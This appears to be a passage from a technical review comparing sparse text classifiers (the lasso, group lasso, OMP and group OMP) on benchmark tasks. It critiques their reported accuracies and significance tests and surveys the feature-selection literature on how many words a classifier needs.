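Even an exact solution would keep many words, especially with sentence groups. Suppose a reviewer writes "We saw this dull film in Leeds", and "dull" is a useful word. The weights in that sentence's group then can't all be zero. Within a nonzero group, the penalty pulls each weight towards zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so if "Leeds" occurs in no other sentence, it keeps a small nonzero weight because it shares a group with "dull". Skianis and colleagues describe the effect as keeping all the weights of a relevant sentence, including those of unimportant words.

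Overlap also makes it harder to drop irrelevant sentences. A sentence about the weather on a dull day is irrelevant to a film's quality, but its group can't go to zero while "dull" has a weight. Every useful word therefore keeps all the sentences containing it in the model, along with many words that occur nowhere else.

Yogatama and Smith expected this, so they added the lasso penalty on single words. The length of the list then depends mainly on the strength of that penalty, which researchers choose for accuracy, as with the ordinary lasso. The type of group is therefore a poor guide to how short the list will be. In Skianis and colleagues' experiments, the sentence models kept 6.4% of the vocabulary for baseball and hockey posts and 99% for posts about atheism and Christianity.

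### Group OMP

OMP, a greedy method that sets the length of the list directly, also has a group version. Swirszcz, Abe and Lozano (2009) introduced it for least squares, as group OMP (GOMP), in *Grouped Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Variable Selection and Prediction*. GOMP adds a whole group of words at each step, and a group's score is the sum of its words' squared scores. Lozano and colleagues tested their version for logistic regression on finding splice sites, the places in a DNA sequence where cells cut out part of a gene's message. It compared favourably with the group lasso in both accuracy and the features it chose.

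Axiotis and Yasuda proved a close link between the lasso and OMP, then showed that it also holds between the group lasso and GOMP.

Adding words to a group never lowers its sum of squares, so GOMP also favours large groups. Skianis and colleagues noticed this when they brought the method to text. In their example, GOMP is more likely to select a group of two good words and 100 bad ones than a group with just the two good words. If each good word scores 3 and each bad word 0.5, the squared scores add up to 18 for the small group and 43 for the large one.

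A more exact score makes the problem worse. It measures how much of the residual a regression on the group's words can explain, and a group with enough words can explain almost any residual. In *Learning Dynamic Feature Selection for Fast Sequential Prediction*, Strubell, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) tried GOMP on tasks such as labelling each word with its part of speech, where each group was a type of feature, such as the identity of the current word. They found that scoring groups by their fit to the training data can quickly cause overfitting. Adding whichever group most improved accuracy on development data worked better.

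Skianis and colleagues instead divide the sum by the number of words in the group. The small group in the example now scores 9 and the large one 0.42. They also allow groups to overlap. When a group enters the model, the algorithm deletes its words from all the other groups, so no word enters twice and the other groups are scored only on the words they have left. The rest of the algorithm follows Logistic-OMP.

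Their last change was to allow each word as a group of one, alongside the word2vec clusters. A group's score is the average of its words' scores, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the best word in any group always scores at least as high as the group. In the eight documents, the spaceflight group averages 14/3, or 4.67, while "space" alone scores 9. As written, the algorithm therefore chooses words one at a time, exactly as Logistic-OMP does, and a larger group can be chosen only in a tie.

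The published results don't fully match that reading. On the medicine and space posts, Skianis and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for overlapping GOMP and 96.4% for OMP. The gap may arise because the two methods ended up with different budgets or ridge strengths after tuning, or because the program scored groups differently from the formula. But they also found that removing the single words made training faster and clearly reduced accuracy, and that the choice of groups was not crucial. Both findings would be expected if single words accounted for most of the accuracy, so the accuracy of overlapping GOMP is weak evidence that grouping words helps.

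### Is a group easier to read than a word?

One of Yogatama and Smith's models predicted whether a paper on language processing would be cited within three years. It used 1,000 LDA topics as groups and set 642 of them to zero. The dropped topics include one with "workshop", "arpa" and "session", which Yogatama and Smith label "acknowledgment", and one with "references", "proceedings" and "abstract". The kept topics include one with "speaker", "acoustic" and "vocabulary", and one with "parser", "chart" and "edges".

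The parsing topic shows how grouping can make words easier to interpret. Next to "parser", the words "chart" and "edges" are recognisable as terms from chart parsing, a standard way of analysing sentences, whereas in an ordinary word list they would suggest diagrams. Someone who knows the field can probably take in the topic's ten words as one idea.

The topics still describe only a small part of this model. It kept 90% of its 42,702 words, or about 38,400. A thousand topics of ten words can cover at most 10,000 different words, so at least 28,400 of the words it kept belonged to no topic. Dropping 642 topics could remove at most 6,420 words. Reading all 358 remaining topics would show the research areas involved but miss most of the words the model uses.

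A kept topic also doesn't show the direction of its effect. A single word's weight is either positive or negative, but a group can contain both, because the penalty depends only on the length of the group's weight vector. We therefore can't tell whether papers about parsing get cited more or less just because the model kept the parsing topic. Nor can we conclude that translation was irrelevant because the model dropped a topic containing "translation" and "english", since both words also occur in a topic that it kept.

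Groups built in other ways are often harder to interpret. For the medicine and space posts, the Brown cluster model dropped 771 of its 5,775 groups, which leaves about 5,000 to read. Brown clusters group words that fit the same grammatical slots, and one kept group contains "reproductive" and "ignition", which point to opposite classes. Skianis and colleagues print a kept word2vec group that is easy to recognise as symptoms ("numbness", "tingling", "dizziness", "fevers"), but also a kept LSI group that combines "nasa" and "shuttle" with "cancer", "tobacco" and "that". The authors chose these few examples, and neither paper tested whether looking at the groups helped readers understand a model.

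Sentences may be more useful for explaining a single decision. In slides on their method, Yogatama and Smith promise "a new kind of interpretability" and show a film review with a number beside each of five passages. Each number is the predicted probability of the class given the whole review, divided by the probability with that passage deleted. One passage has a ratio of 1.52, so deleting it would cut the probability by about a third, while the other four have ratios between 1.00 and 1.02. A reader can check one decisive passage in context much more easily than a list of weights. However, the calculation works equally well with ridge or the lasso, because it only requires deleting a passage and scoring the review again.

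## How many words does each method keep, and how accurate is it?

Skianis and colleagues made the fullest comparison of these methods on text, running ridge, the lasso, the elastic net, five kinds of group lasso, OMP and GOMP on the same ten tasks. On average, OMP kept about 3% of the vocabulary and was about three percentage points more accurate than the lasso and two more than ridge. However, some of the results behind these averages come from very small test sets or comparisons with weak baselines, and a few are inconsistent with each other.

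In four of the tasks, the classifier predicts which of two related discussion groups a post came from: medicine or space ("science"), baseball or hockey ("sports"), atheism or Christianity ("religion"), and IBM or Mac hardware ("computer"). In a fifth ("vote"), it predicts whether the member of the US Congress who gave a speech voted for or against the bill. In the other five, it classifies reviews as positive or negative, with one task for films and one for each of four kinds of Amazon product. The first five tasks have 717 to 860 test documents each, and the review tasks have 200 each. Skianis and colleagues chose small collections to make the effect of regularisation easier to see.

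Every method was tuned on development sets of 200 to 360 documents. Ridge and the lasso each had five possible regularization strengths, from 0.01 to 100 in factors of ten. The elastic net has two strengths to set, which gives 25 combinations, and the group lasso has three settings, which give 125. OMP combined the same five ridge strengths with a choice of list lengths up to 2,000 words. If the lengths went up in steps of 100, as the paper suggests, OMP had 100 candidate models on each task, compared with five for the lasso.

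### The results on ten tasks

Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the percentage of the vocabulary with a nonzero weight. Ridge always keeps 100%. The last column gives the range over the five kinds of group lasso.

| Task | Ridge | Elastic net | Lasso | OMP | GOMP | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 95.4 | 95.4 / 63 | 91.6 / 1 | 96.4 / 2.7 | 95.3 / 5.8 | 94.2–96.8 / 19–86 |
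| Sports | 92.5 | 92.0 / 5 | 90.7 / 1 | 94.9 / 1.8 | 95.1 / 7.7 | 94.6–96.6 / 6–60 |
| Religion | 89.5 | 89.0 / 3 | 87.6 / 1.1 | 90.2 / 1.5 | 90.2 / 1.5 | 90.7–93.4 / 10–99 |
| Computer | 86.9 | 85.6 / 7 | 84.3 / 1.6 | 87.6 / 0.6 | 90.2 / 4.9 | 88.5–91.1 / 18–77 |
| Vote | 61.6 | 62.2 / 8 | 64.3 / 0.1 | 68.4 / 5 | 68.7 / 1.5 | 64.0–65.8 / 13–97 |
| Films | 87.0 | 87.5 / 59 | 86.0 / 1.3 | 86.0 / 0.9 | 85.0 / 2.3 | 89.0–90.0 / 55–90 |
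| Books | 76.0 | 78.0 / 14 | 77.0 / 3.3 | 80.0 / 4.6 | 80.5 / 8.3 | 78.5–80.0 / 41–99 |
| DVDs | 77.0 | 76.0 / 28 | 73.5 / 2 | 78.5 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 9 | 78.5–80.5 / 8–64 |
| Electronics | 80.0 | 82.5 / 6 | 80.0 / 4 | 83.0 / 6.3 | 80.0 / 12 | 80.0–82.0 / 8–43 |
| Kitchen | 77.5 | 80.0 / 79 | 80.0 / 4.5 | 82.5 / 4.3 | 83.0 / 6.5 | 84.0–86.0 / 27–75 |
| Mean | 82.3 | 82.8 / 27 | 81.5 / 2 | 84.8 / 3 | 85.0 / 6 | 85.0–85.5 / 33–54 |

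On the science task, OMP keeps about 700 of 25,787 words and reaches 96.4% accuracy. The lasso keeps about 260 words and reaches 91.6%, while ridge keeps all of them and reaches 95.4%. OMP leaves out 97% of the vocabulary and still classifies eight more posts correctly than ridge. If that result holds, a classifier can use a short word list without losing accuracy, at least compared with ridge.

The group lasso is slightly more accurate than OMP on average, by 0.3 to 0.7 points depending on the kind of group, but it keeps at least ten times as many words. All five kinds of group beat OMP on religion, computer, films and kitchen goods. None of the five is consistently the best. Latent semantic indexing topics and word2vec clusters have the highest mean accuracy, while sentence groups are the best on sports and religion and the worst on science. Picking the best kind for each task would give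 a mean of 86.2%, but that requires seeing the test results first.

GOMP keeps about twice as many words as OMP, but fewer than the group lasso, and its accuracy is on average a quarter of a point higher than OMP's. It is the most accurate method on vote, books and DVDs, and the least accurate on films. On books, it classifies just one more review correctly than the best group lasso.

Skianis and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of adjacent words, and fastText, which averages learned word vectors, from scratch on the same tasks. The better of OMP and GOMP beat both networks on seven tasks and lost to one of them on religion, films and kitchen goods. The networks were at a disadvantage because they had about a thousand training documents and no pre-trained vectors. Skianis and colleagues write that pre-trained vectors and tuning would improve the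 networks' results but take significantly more time. Some of the network results can't come from one run on 200 reviews, since an accuracy of 74.2% on books would mean 148.4 correct answers. The networks probably had different test sets, or their scores are averages.

### What the earlier papers add

Most of the ten-task comparison repeats results that Skianis and colleagues published in 2016, so it isn't independent confirmation of them. The accuracies for ridge, the lasso, the elastic net and all five kinds of group lasso are identical in the two papers, as are the baseline training times. Only the OMP and GOMP results were new in 2018. The one size that changed was the lasso's on the vote task, which fell from 1% of the words (about 200) in the 2016 paper to 0.1% (about 20) in the later one.

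Yogatama and Smith provide a more independent check because they trained their own baselines on the four newsgroup tasks and the vote task. Their test sets were the same sizes, but they prepared the text differently and had different vocabularies. They also tried a sixth penalty strength, 1,000. The table compares their 2014 results with the later ones, with approximate word counts in brackets.

| Task | Ridge, 2014 | Ridge, 2018 | Lasso, 2014 | Lasso, 2018 | OMP, 2018 |
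|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 91.9 | 95.4 | 90.6 (300) | 91.6 (260) | 96.4 (700) |
| Sports | 93.3 | 92.5 | 91.1 (420) | 90.7 (220) | 94.9 (400) |
| Religion | 92.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 (70) | 87.6 (210) | 90.2 (300) |
| Computer | 86.7 | 86.9 | 85.8 (420) | 84.3 (260) | 87.6 (100) |
| Vote | 72.8 | 61.6 | 73.1 (490) | 64.3 (20) | 68.4 (1,000) |

The most reliable finding here is that the lasso is less accurate than ridge. It scores 0.9 to 3.8 points lower on all four newsgroup tasks, in both sets of experiments. Yogatama and Smith also found it less accurate on two of their other three tasks, which used sentences from film reviews, research papers and legislative bills.

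OMP compares less well with the older baselines than with the newer ones. On religion, the 2014 lasso gets 90.5% with about 70 words, which is slightly more accurate than OMP with 300. On vote, the 2014 lasso beats OMP by almost five points with half as many words. The vote baselines in the later papers look especially poor. Ridge gets 61.6% there, barely better than the 58.4% from always guessing the more common answer, whereas the 2014 ridge model reached 72.8%. OMP's lead of nearly seven points over ridge on this task is its largest anywhere, but it is probably due more to the weak baseline than to OMP.

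Ridge scored 3.5 points higher on science in 2018 than in 2014, so the later baselines were not bad on every task. But changes in text preparation and training evidently shift a method's accuracy by several points, as much as most of the gaps between methods in the ten-task table. OMP was not run on the 2014 versions of the data, so its accuracy there is unknown.

In the 2014 results, the lasso doesn't always produce a short list. To predict whether a research paper would be cited, it kept 31% of 42,702 words, or about 13,200, and was still 2.8 points less accurate than ridge. Group lasso models aren't always large, either. With groups from parse trees, the science model kept 2% of its words (about 600) and got 92.7%, against 91.9% for ridge. With sentence groups, it kept 12% and got 96.2%. In the later papers, sentence groups kept 86% of the words on science but got only 94.2%, so keeping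 more words didn't improve accuracy even with the same kind of group.

Yogatama and Smith found that at least one group lasso beat ridge, the lasso and the elastic net on seven of their eight tasks. The exception was predicting whether a Congressional committee would recommend a bill. That task had 37,850 training documents, many times more than the others, and the lasso, ridge and every group method scored between 87.7% and 88.5%. The choice of regularisation seems to matter much less when there is enough data, though this task also left little room to improve, because always guessing the more common outcome gets 87.4%.

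Adding features can sharply reduce a sparse model's accuracy. In a side experiment, Yogatama and Smith added Brown clusters to the newsgroup models alongside the single-word features. The lasso's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 55.7% on the computer task, not far above chance, but rose from 90.5% to 95.0% on the religion task. Yogatama and Smith had built the clusters from the training documents alone, and they suspected severe overfitting in the sparse models.

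### Is OMP ahead because it keeps more words?

Skianis and colleagues conclude that OMP is more accurate than the lasso and about as sparse. But OMP keeps more words than the lasso on seven of the ten tasks, so part of its lead may come from using more words rather than choosing better ones. The word counts below are converted from percentages. The OMP counts all fit multiples of 100 if the percentages were truncated rather than rounded, which suggests that the list lengths increased in steps of 100.

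| Task | Words kept by the lasso | Words kept by OMP | OMP's lead over the lasso, in test documents | OMP's lead over ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 260 | 700 | 38 | 8 |
| Sports | 220 | 400 | 34 | 20 |
| Religion | 210 | 300 | 19 | 5 |
| Computer | 260 | 100 | 26 | 6 |
| Vote | 20 | 1,000 | 35 | 58 |
| Films | 570 | 400 | 0 | −2 |
| Books | 710 | 1,000 | 6 | 8 |
| DVDs | 420 | 600 | 10 | 3 |
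| Electronics | 440 | 700 | 6 | 6 |
| Kitchen | 420 | 400 | 5 | 10 |

On science, the lasso kept 260 words and OMP kept 700, and these results don't show how a 700-word lasso would have performed. A lasso of that size may never have been tested, because the five penalty strengths were a factor of ten apart and the number of words can change greatly from one strength to the next. If a strength of 1 gave 260 words and a strength of 0.1 gave several thousand, the best lasso may have been between those sizes. OMP could stop at any of about twenty word counts.

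The three tasks on which OMP keeps fewer words than the lasso are therefore the most informative. The two methods are equally accurate on films. On kitchen goods, OMP classifies five more of the 200 reviews correctly. On computer, it classifies 26 more of the 777 posts correctly and keeps 100 words to the lasso's 260. The computer result is by far the best evidence that OMP picks better words or gives them better weights.

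The reported size of that model conflicts with another result in the same paper. Skianis and colleagues plotted OMP's accuracy on the development posts against the number of words for each of the four newsgroup tasks, and named the best number for each.

| Task | Best length on the development posts | Size of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 700 | 700 |
| Sports | 1,100 | 400 |
| Religion | 400 | 300 |
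| Computer | 1,500 | 100 |

Only the science task matches. The plot may show a single ridge strength while the final models use others, which would explain the differences without any mistake. But if the final model for the computer task really had 1,500 words, OMP would have used almost six times as many words as the lasso, and the best evidence for OMP at a smaller size would disappear. Training time suggests that the smaller number is right. OMP took 4 seconds on this task and refits the model after every word, so 1,500 words would leave less than three milliseconds per refit, compared with 40 milliseconds for 100 words.

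The plot gives only a rough idea of how many words OMP needs. Skianis and colleagues report that accuracy levels off or drops after about 1,000 words, which they attribute to overfitting, yet two of their four best lengths are above 1,000 words. The development set for the computer task has 234 posts. At an accuracy of around 90%, a result on a set of that size would vary by chance by about two percentage points in either direction, so another sample could easily change which of two lengths scores higher, even if they differ by hundreds of words.

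OMP may also have better weights, since a lasso strong enough to leave only 260 words also shrinks their weights a lot. Retraining with ridge on the words the lasso kept would show how much of the gap this explains, but none of these papers tried it.

### What 200 reviews can settle

On films, OMP and the lasso both get 86.0%, ridge gets 87.0% and the elastic net 87.5%, so Skianis and colleagues are wrong to write that OMP beats the other three on every dataset. The leads over OMP amount to only two or three reviews, which is no reason to prefer ridge. The same caution applies to the review tasks that OMP wins.

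The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n documents is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% on 200 reviews, that is 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 74.5% to 85.5%. All the electronics results fall inside this interval. For 95.4% on the 790 science posts, the standard error is 0.7 points and the interval is about 94% to 97%, which includes OMP's 96.4% but not the lasso's 91.6%.

These intervals are too wide for comparing two models on the same documents, because both models tend to misclassify many of the same reviews. The sign test instead uses only the documents that exactly one model classifies correctly, and measures whether they split between the models more unevenly than coin tosses would. If two models disagree on 30 of 200 reviews, the split must be at least 21 to 9 to be significant at the 5% level, a lead of 12 reviews, or six percentage points. OMP's largest lead over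 the lasso on any review task is ten reviews, on DVDs.

Skianis and colleagues used this kind of test to compare their models with the lasso, and marked significant differences with an asterisk. OMP has an asterisk on all four newsgroup tasks and on vote, which is plausible given its leads of 19 to 38 documents. It also has one on films, but that must be an error, because OMP and the lasso are equally accurate there. Each model is therefore right on the same number of the reviews they disagree on, so no sign test could find a difference.

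GOMP's asterisk for significance on books is doubtful too. GOMP got 39 reviews wrong and the lasso got 46 wrong. That lead of seven is significant in a two-sided test only if the models disagree on nine reviews or fewer, which would require the lasso to have also missed at least 38 of GOMP's 39. Even a one-sided test would require at least 36. The models are unlikely to agree that closely because their word lists are so different, one with about 1,800 words and the other with 710.

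A missing asterisk may also mean only that no test was run. In 2016, Skianis and colleagues tested only the three kinds of group they had introduced, and the later paper copied their asterisks. So sentence groups have no asterisk on sports, even though their accuracy of 96.6% is the highest of any method and groups with lower accuracy have one. More importantly, none of the asterisks marks a comparison of OMP with ridge. On science, OMP's lead of eight posts over ridge would be significant only if the two models disagreed on at most 12 of the 790.

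OMP was probably better than the lasso, with each tuned as it was here. The ten tasks together give stronger evidence of this than any one of them. OMP beats the lasso on nine and ties on one, which would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. On the five review tasks combined, it classifies 27 more of the 1,000 reviews correctly than the lasso does. It also beats ridge on nine of the ten tasks. The results don't separate the effect of OMP's choice of words from the effects of longer lists, finer tuning and less shrinkage.

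### Training time

The published training times cover a single run with the settings already chosen. The group lasso with sentence groups was the slowest method, taking from 43 seconds on the computer task to 248 seconds on the religion task. On the newsgroup tasks, the other group methods took 4 to 20 seconds, the lasso took 7 to 12, and ridge took at most 3.

Choosing the settings multiplies these times. If each of the 125 combinations for sentence groups took 248 seconds, tuning on the religion posts would take more than eight hours on one machine, although the runs can go in parallel. The lasso needs five runs, which take about a minute in total. OMP also needs five, one for each ridge strength, but each run has to continue until it has selected 2,000 words, refitting the model 2,000 times. The 4 seconds for OMP on the computer posts leave out nearly all of that work.

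None of this is a serious obstacle with a thousand documents, but with millions of documents or a much larger vocabulary, the number of refits could determine which method is practical.

### A comparison at equal word counts

Testing whether OMP chooses better words would require training the lasso at many closely spaced penalties and comparing it with OMP at matching word counts, such as 100 and 200. The same classifier, tuned the same way, would then be trained on each list, so that shrinkage doesn't count against the lasso. The lists should also come from many random splits of the data instead of one. Each product collection has 2,000 reviews, and ten-fold cross-validation would test on every review once, a tenth of them at a time, which would cut the standard error from 2.8 points to about 0.9. Skianis and colleagues published their code and data, so the experiment would not take much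 work.

*Naive Feature Selection* (Askari, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, 2019) used much of this design on five sentiment datasets. Each selection method kept 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the features, and the same three types of classifier were then trained on those features. The methods included the lasso, logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and recursive elimination, which trains a model, drops the words with the smallest weights and repeats. The paper's own method was a sparse version of naive Bayes, a linear classifier that calculates each weight directly from how often the word occurs in each class.

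Askari and colleagues compared methods on 50,000 film reviews, using half for testing. Sparse naive Bayes was about as accurate as the best of the other methods. With that many test reviews, the standard error is only about 0.2 points, so a large advantage for any of the leading methods would have been visible. Simpler methods, such as keeping the largest weights of an ordinary naive Bayes model, did clearly worse. At 5% of the words, logistic regression with a lasso penalty took more than 1,000 times as long as sparse naive Bayes, not counting the time needed to find a penalty that gave the right number of words. The comparison didn't include OMP, but it still makes it less likely that the choice between good selection methods changes accuracy by three or four points when the lists are the same length.

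No later study seems to have repeated the ten-task comparison. The nearest test of OMP against the lasso is on genes instead of words. *A generalised OMP algorithm for feature selection* (Tsagris, Papadovasilakis and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on dozens of simulated datasets and on real measurements of gene activity, which, like text data, have far more features than samples (tens of thousands against a few hundred). In the simulations, where the relevant features were known, OMP selected fewer irrelevant ones and predicted better than the lasso with the same number of features. On the real data, OMP predicted about as well as a normally tuned lasso while keeping fewer genes. When the two kept similar numbers of genes, the conclusions from the simulations roughly held.

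This supports OMP on the point that the text experiments leave open. OMP also kept fewer features than the lasso on the gene data, though it usually kept more on text. The difference may come from the stopping rule, since Tsagris and colleagues stopped adding genes when a statistical criterion no longer improved enough, while Skianis and colleagues chose the model size that did best on the development documents. The gene version of OMP also first puts all features on the same scale, which the text version doesn't do. Word counts are mostly zeros, and some words are far more frequent than others, so the gene results may not carry over to text.

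OMP isn't necessarily the best greedy method either. *Sparse Convex Optimization via Adaptively Regularized Hard Thresholding* (2020) compares it with methods that start from the features OMP selects and then swap features in and out. At the same number of features, two of these generally fitted the training data better than OMP, including on classification tasks with log loss. The comparison used collections such as census records and house prices, and the paper presents only the datasets on which the methods differed significantly. With twenty times as many words as documents, a better fit to the training data may not improve accuracy on new documents, so the swapping methods would need testing on held-out text.

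## How short can the word list be before accuracy falls?

On the ten tasks, OMP kept between 100 and 1,000 words, more than most people could keep in mind. Those lengths were tuned for accuracy, so they don't show how far accuracy would have fallen with a shorter list. Text researchers already disagreed about how many words a classifier needs in the 1990s, when the main reason to discard words was to save computation. Some found that a classifier could do without nearly all its vocabulary, while others argued that almost every word carries useful information.

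### Discarding most of the vocabulary

*A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (Yang and Pedersen, 1997) compared five ways of ranking words. One was information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word occurs in a document reduces uncertainty about the document's class. On Reuters news stories, removing up to 98% of the words, starting with those that had the lowest information gain, improved accuracy. Ranking words by the number of documents that contain them worked about as well, so much of the benefit may have come from dropping rare words. Mutual information, a score that favours rare words, did relatively poorly.

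The classifier in that Reuters result was k-nearest neighbours, which labels a document using the labels of the most similar training documents. It doesn't learn a weight for each word, so irrelevant words distort the similarities. A linear classifier can give such words small weights, so it may benefit less from their removal.

Forman (2003) ran a much larger test with a linear support vector machine (SVM) in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification*. It covered 229 yes-or-no tasks, twelve ways of scoring words, and lists of 10 to 2,000 words. The tasks averaged 31 negative documents for every positive one, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be about 97% accurate. Forman therefore relied mainly on the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of documents labelled positive that are positive) and recall (the share of positive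 documents that the classifier finds).

Only two of the twelve scores ever beat using all the words. Information gain did so slightly, and Forman's own score, bi-normal separation, did so clearly. Bi-normal separation worked best with 500 to 1,000 words, but information gain did better with only 20 to 50. Bi-normal separation takes the shares of positive and negative documents that contain a word, converts each share to a position on a bell curve, and measures the distance between the two positions. A word found in 5% of negative documents and no positive ones scores about 1.65, which would have put it among the top 100 words on one of Forman's tasks, where the cutoff was 1.42. Forman found that including such words, which count against a class, improves recall.

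Two features of the design make the shorter lists look better than they might otherwise. Forman left the SVM at its default settings, and better regularisation might have removed some of the gain from selection. "All the words" also excluded very rare ones in most of the collections. In a set of computer science abstracts, dropping words that occurred fewer than three times removed 7,333 of about 12,500, so a list of 1,000 words held roughly a fifth of those left.

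### Joachims's case for keeping the words

Joachims (1998), in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, concluded instead that a good classifier should combine many words. He ranked 9,962 words by information gain for the Reuters category "acq" (company acquisitions), divided the ranking into six bands, and trained a separate naive Bayes classifier on each. Even the classifier trained only on the words ranked 4,001 to 9,962 did much better than chance, and Joachims thought it unlikely that all these words were redundant.

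The experiment shows that low-ranked words contain information, but it doesn't show that they add information to the higher-ranked words. In the eight documents, a classifier using only "orbit" would beat guessing, but "orbit" adds nothing once "space" is on the list. Testing Joachims's conclusion would require adding the low-ranked words to a classifier that already uses the top 1,000 words.

In Joachims's main comparison, SVMs using all 9,962 words beat four older methods, three of which did best with 1,000 words. This shows that SVMs can handle a large vocabulary. But Joachims didn't run them on shorter lists, so this comparison also doesn't show whether they need all those words.

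His results for individual categories are more informative. C4.5, one of the older methods, builds a decision tree that tests one word at a time, so it can classify a document using very few words. The table compares it with a linear SVM. The scores are break-even points, the values at which precision equals recall.

| Reuters category | Decision tree (C4.5) | Linear SVM, all words |
|---|---|---|
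| corn | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| wheat | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| acquisitions | 85.3 | 92.6 |
| trade | 59.2 | 69.2 |
| interest | 49.1 | 69.8 |

A story about corn nearly always contains the word "corn", so a tree can identify it with a few questions. Stories about interest rates or acquisitions use more varied language, and words such as "interest" have other meanings, so the SVM benefits from combining weaker clues. The tree's small leads on corn and wheat could be luck, especially since Joachims chose the number of words for C4.5 by its results on the test documents. Its 21-point deficit on interest is much less likely to be luck.

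### What decides how many words a task needs

Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2004), in *Text Categorization with Many Redundant Features*, looked for tasks like the corn category and described a class of problems in which most words are relevant but a few capture the concept concisely. On these problems, C4.5 was significantly more accurate than an SVM that used the full vocabulary, but aggressive feature selection made the SVM slightly more accurate than C4.5. Keeping every word can therefore lower accuracy even when most words are relevant, as Joachims argued they are. One likely reason is that regularisation spreads the weight across related words. If the weight is spread across "corn" and a hundred other farming words, a story that mentions corn but little else about farming gets a low score.

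The amount of training data also matters. A classifier loses little by dropping a word that occurs in only three training documents. With a hundred times as many documents, the same word might occur in about 300 and be worth keeping. But more data also makes word selection more reliable. In *Large-Scale Bayesian Logistic Regression for Text Categorization*, Genkin, Lewis and Madigan (2007) trained logistic regression with a Laplace prior, which is equivalent to the lasso penalty. Their compact models were at least as effective as SVMs and as ridge combined with a separate selection step.

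The lasso did better here than on the newsgroup tasks, where it was less accurate than ridge. Better tuning may be part of the reason, since Genkin and colleagues tried penalty settings about a factor of three apart instead of ten. The ratio of words to documents may also have contributed. In *A sparse version of the ridge logistic regression for large-scale text categorization*, Aseervatham and colleagues (2011) say the lasso performs worse than ridge when features outnumber training documents or are highly correlated. Both conditions hold on the newsgroup tasks.

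A shorter word list can also free memory for more training documents. Brank and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Selection Using Linear Support Vector Machines*, worked with a Reuters collection of more than 800,000 documents, too large for the memory of many computers at the time. They trained an SVM on some of the documents, dropped the words with the smallest weights, and used the memory this saved to train on more documents. This preserved performance with a much smaller vocabulary. When memory is limited, a fair test compares a short list trained on many documents with a long list trained on fewer.

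When memory isn't a constraint, a well-regularised classifier may gain nothing from feature selection. In simulations with up to 5,000 features, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2006) found that no selection method improved the accuracy of an SVM, and that all tended to discard many relevant features. They confirmed the results on gene activity data but didn't test text.

A sentiment classifier probably needs more words than a classifier for a narrow topic, because people can praise or criticise something in many ways. In the ten-task comparison, OMP kept more words on average for reviews than for newsgroup posts, but this is only weak support because the lengths were chosen using small development sets.

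### Would a better search give a shorter list?

Forman's method scores each word separately, so it can fill a list with near-duplicates. The lasso and OMP avoid much of this redundancy but don't guarantee the best list of a given length. Searching for the best list was impractical for decades, so nobody could check how much this mattered. In 2016, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder expressed the search as a mixed integer program, a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables represent the decisions to keep or drop each feature. Commercial solvers could then find optimal or nearly optimal subsets from about a thousand features. In the 2016 simulations, the best subset consistently predicted better than the lasso and forward stepwise selection.

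Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated the simulations with more noise and got a different result. They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. The best subset generally did better than the lasso when this ratio was high, and worse when it was low. Forward stepwise selection, which adds features one at a time, performed much like the best subset throughout, so the exhaustive search gained little. Hastie and colleagues expected OMP to behave like forward stepwise selection, but they didn't test it.

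The lasso is more accurate on noisy data because searching through many subsets can cause overfitting. Among thousands of possible word lists, some fit the training labels well by chance, and best-subset selection picks the one that fits best. Forward stepwise selection has the same problem to a lesser degree. The lasso's shrinkage limits the damage from a badly chosen feature, but when there is little noise, it gives good features too little weight.

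Accuracy gives a rough estimate of a text task's signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the best possible classifier is right with the same probability a on every document. The predictable share of the variance is then (2a − 1)². At 95% accuracy, about what the best models reach on medicine and space posts, the share is 0.81 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 4.3. At 86%, as on the film reviews, the ratio is 1.1, and at 73%, the best ridge result on the congressional votes, it is 0.27. These figures are only a guide, because real documents vary in difficulty and the best possible classifier may do better than these models.

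They suggest that greedy selection should do best on the newsgroups and the lasso on the votes. The results only partly fit this. OMP clearly beat the lasso on the newsgroups and tied with it on films, and the lasso's 2014 result on votes was better than OMP's later one. But OMP also led on all four kinds of product review, where accuracies near 80% imply a ratio of about 0.6. Logistic-OMP includes a ridge term, which gives it some of the protection against noise that plain stepwise selection lacks.

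### Separating selection from shrinkage

The overall winner in the simulations was the relaxed lasso, a cheap modification of the ordinary one. It takes the features that the lasso keeps, refits them by least squares without a penalty, and mixes the two sets of weights:

relaxed weight = γ × lasso weight + (1 − γ) × refitted weight

The relaxed lasso is the ordinary lasso when γ = 1 and has no shrinkage when γ = 0. With λ and γ tuned together, it roughly matched the lasso on noisy data and best subset selection on cleaner data. On a problem with 500 observations and 100 features, Hastie and colleagues computed it for 100 values of λ and ten of γ in less than a hundredth of a second.

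In the eight-document example, the lasso at λ = 1 keeps "space" and "doctor", with weights of 2/3 and −1/2. Refitting gives 1 and −1, and an equal mix of the lasso and refitted weights gives 5/6 and −3/4. The ordinary lasso gives "space" and "doctor" these mixed weights only at λ = 0.5, where it also adds "launch". "Launch" is useful here, but in a real vocabulary a lower penalty also adds words that fit the training labels by accident. The relaxed lasso can shorten the list because it can shrink the weights of good words less without adding more words.

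The relaxed lasso chooses from the same word lists as the ordinary lasso. Its success on cleaner data therefore also suggests that the best subset's advantage there came largely from shrinking the coefficients less and from using shorter lists that were already on the lasso's path.

### Charging for each word

Another way to shorten the list is to penalise its length directly. Dedieu, Hazimeh and Mazumder (2020), in *Learning Sparse Classifiers*, minimise

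average loss + λ₀ × (number of nonzero weights) + a ridge or lasso penalty

The middle term charges the same for every word, whatever its weight. The last term limits overfitting on noisy data.

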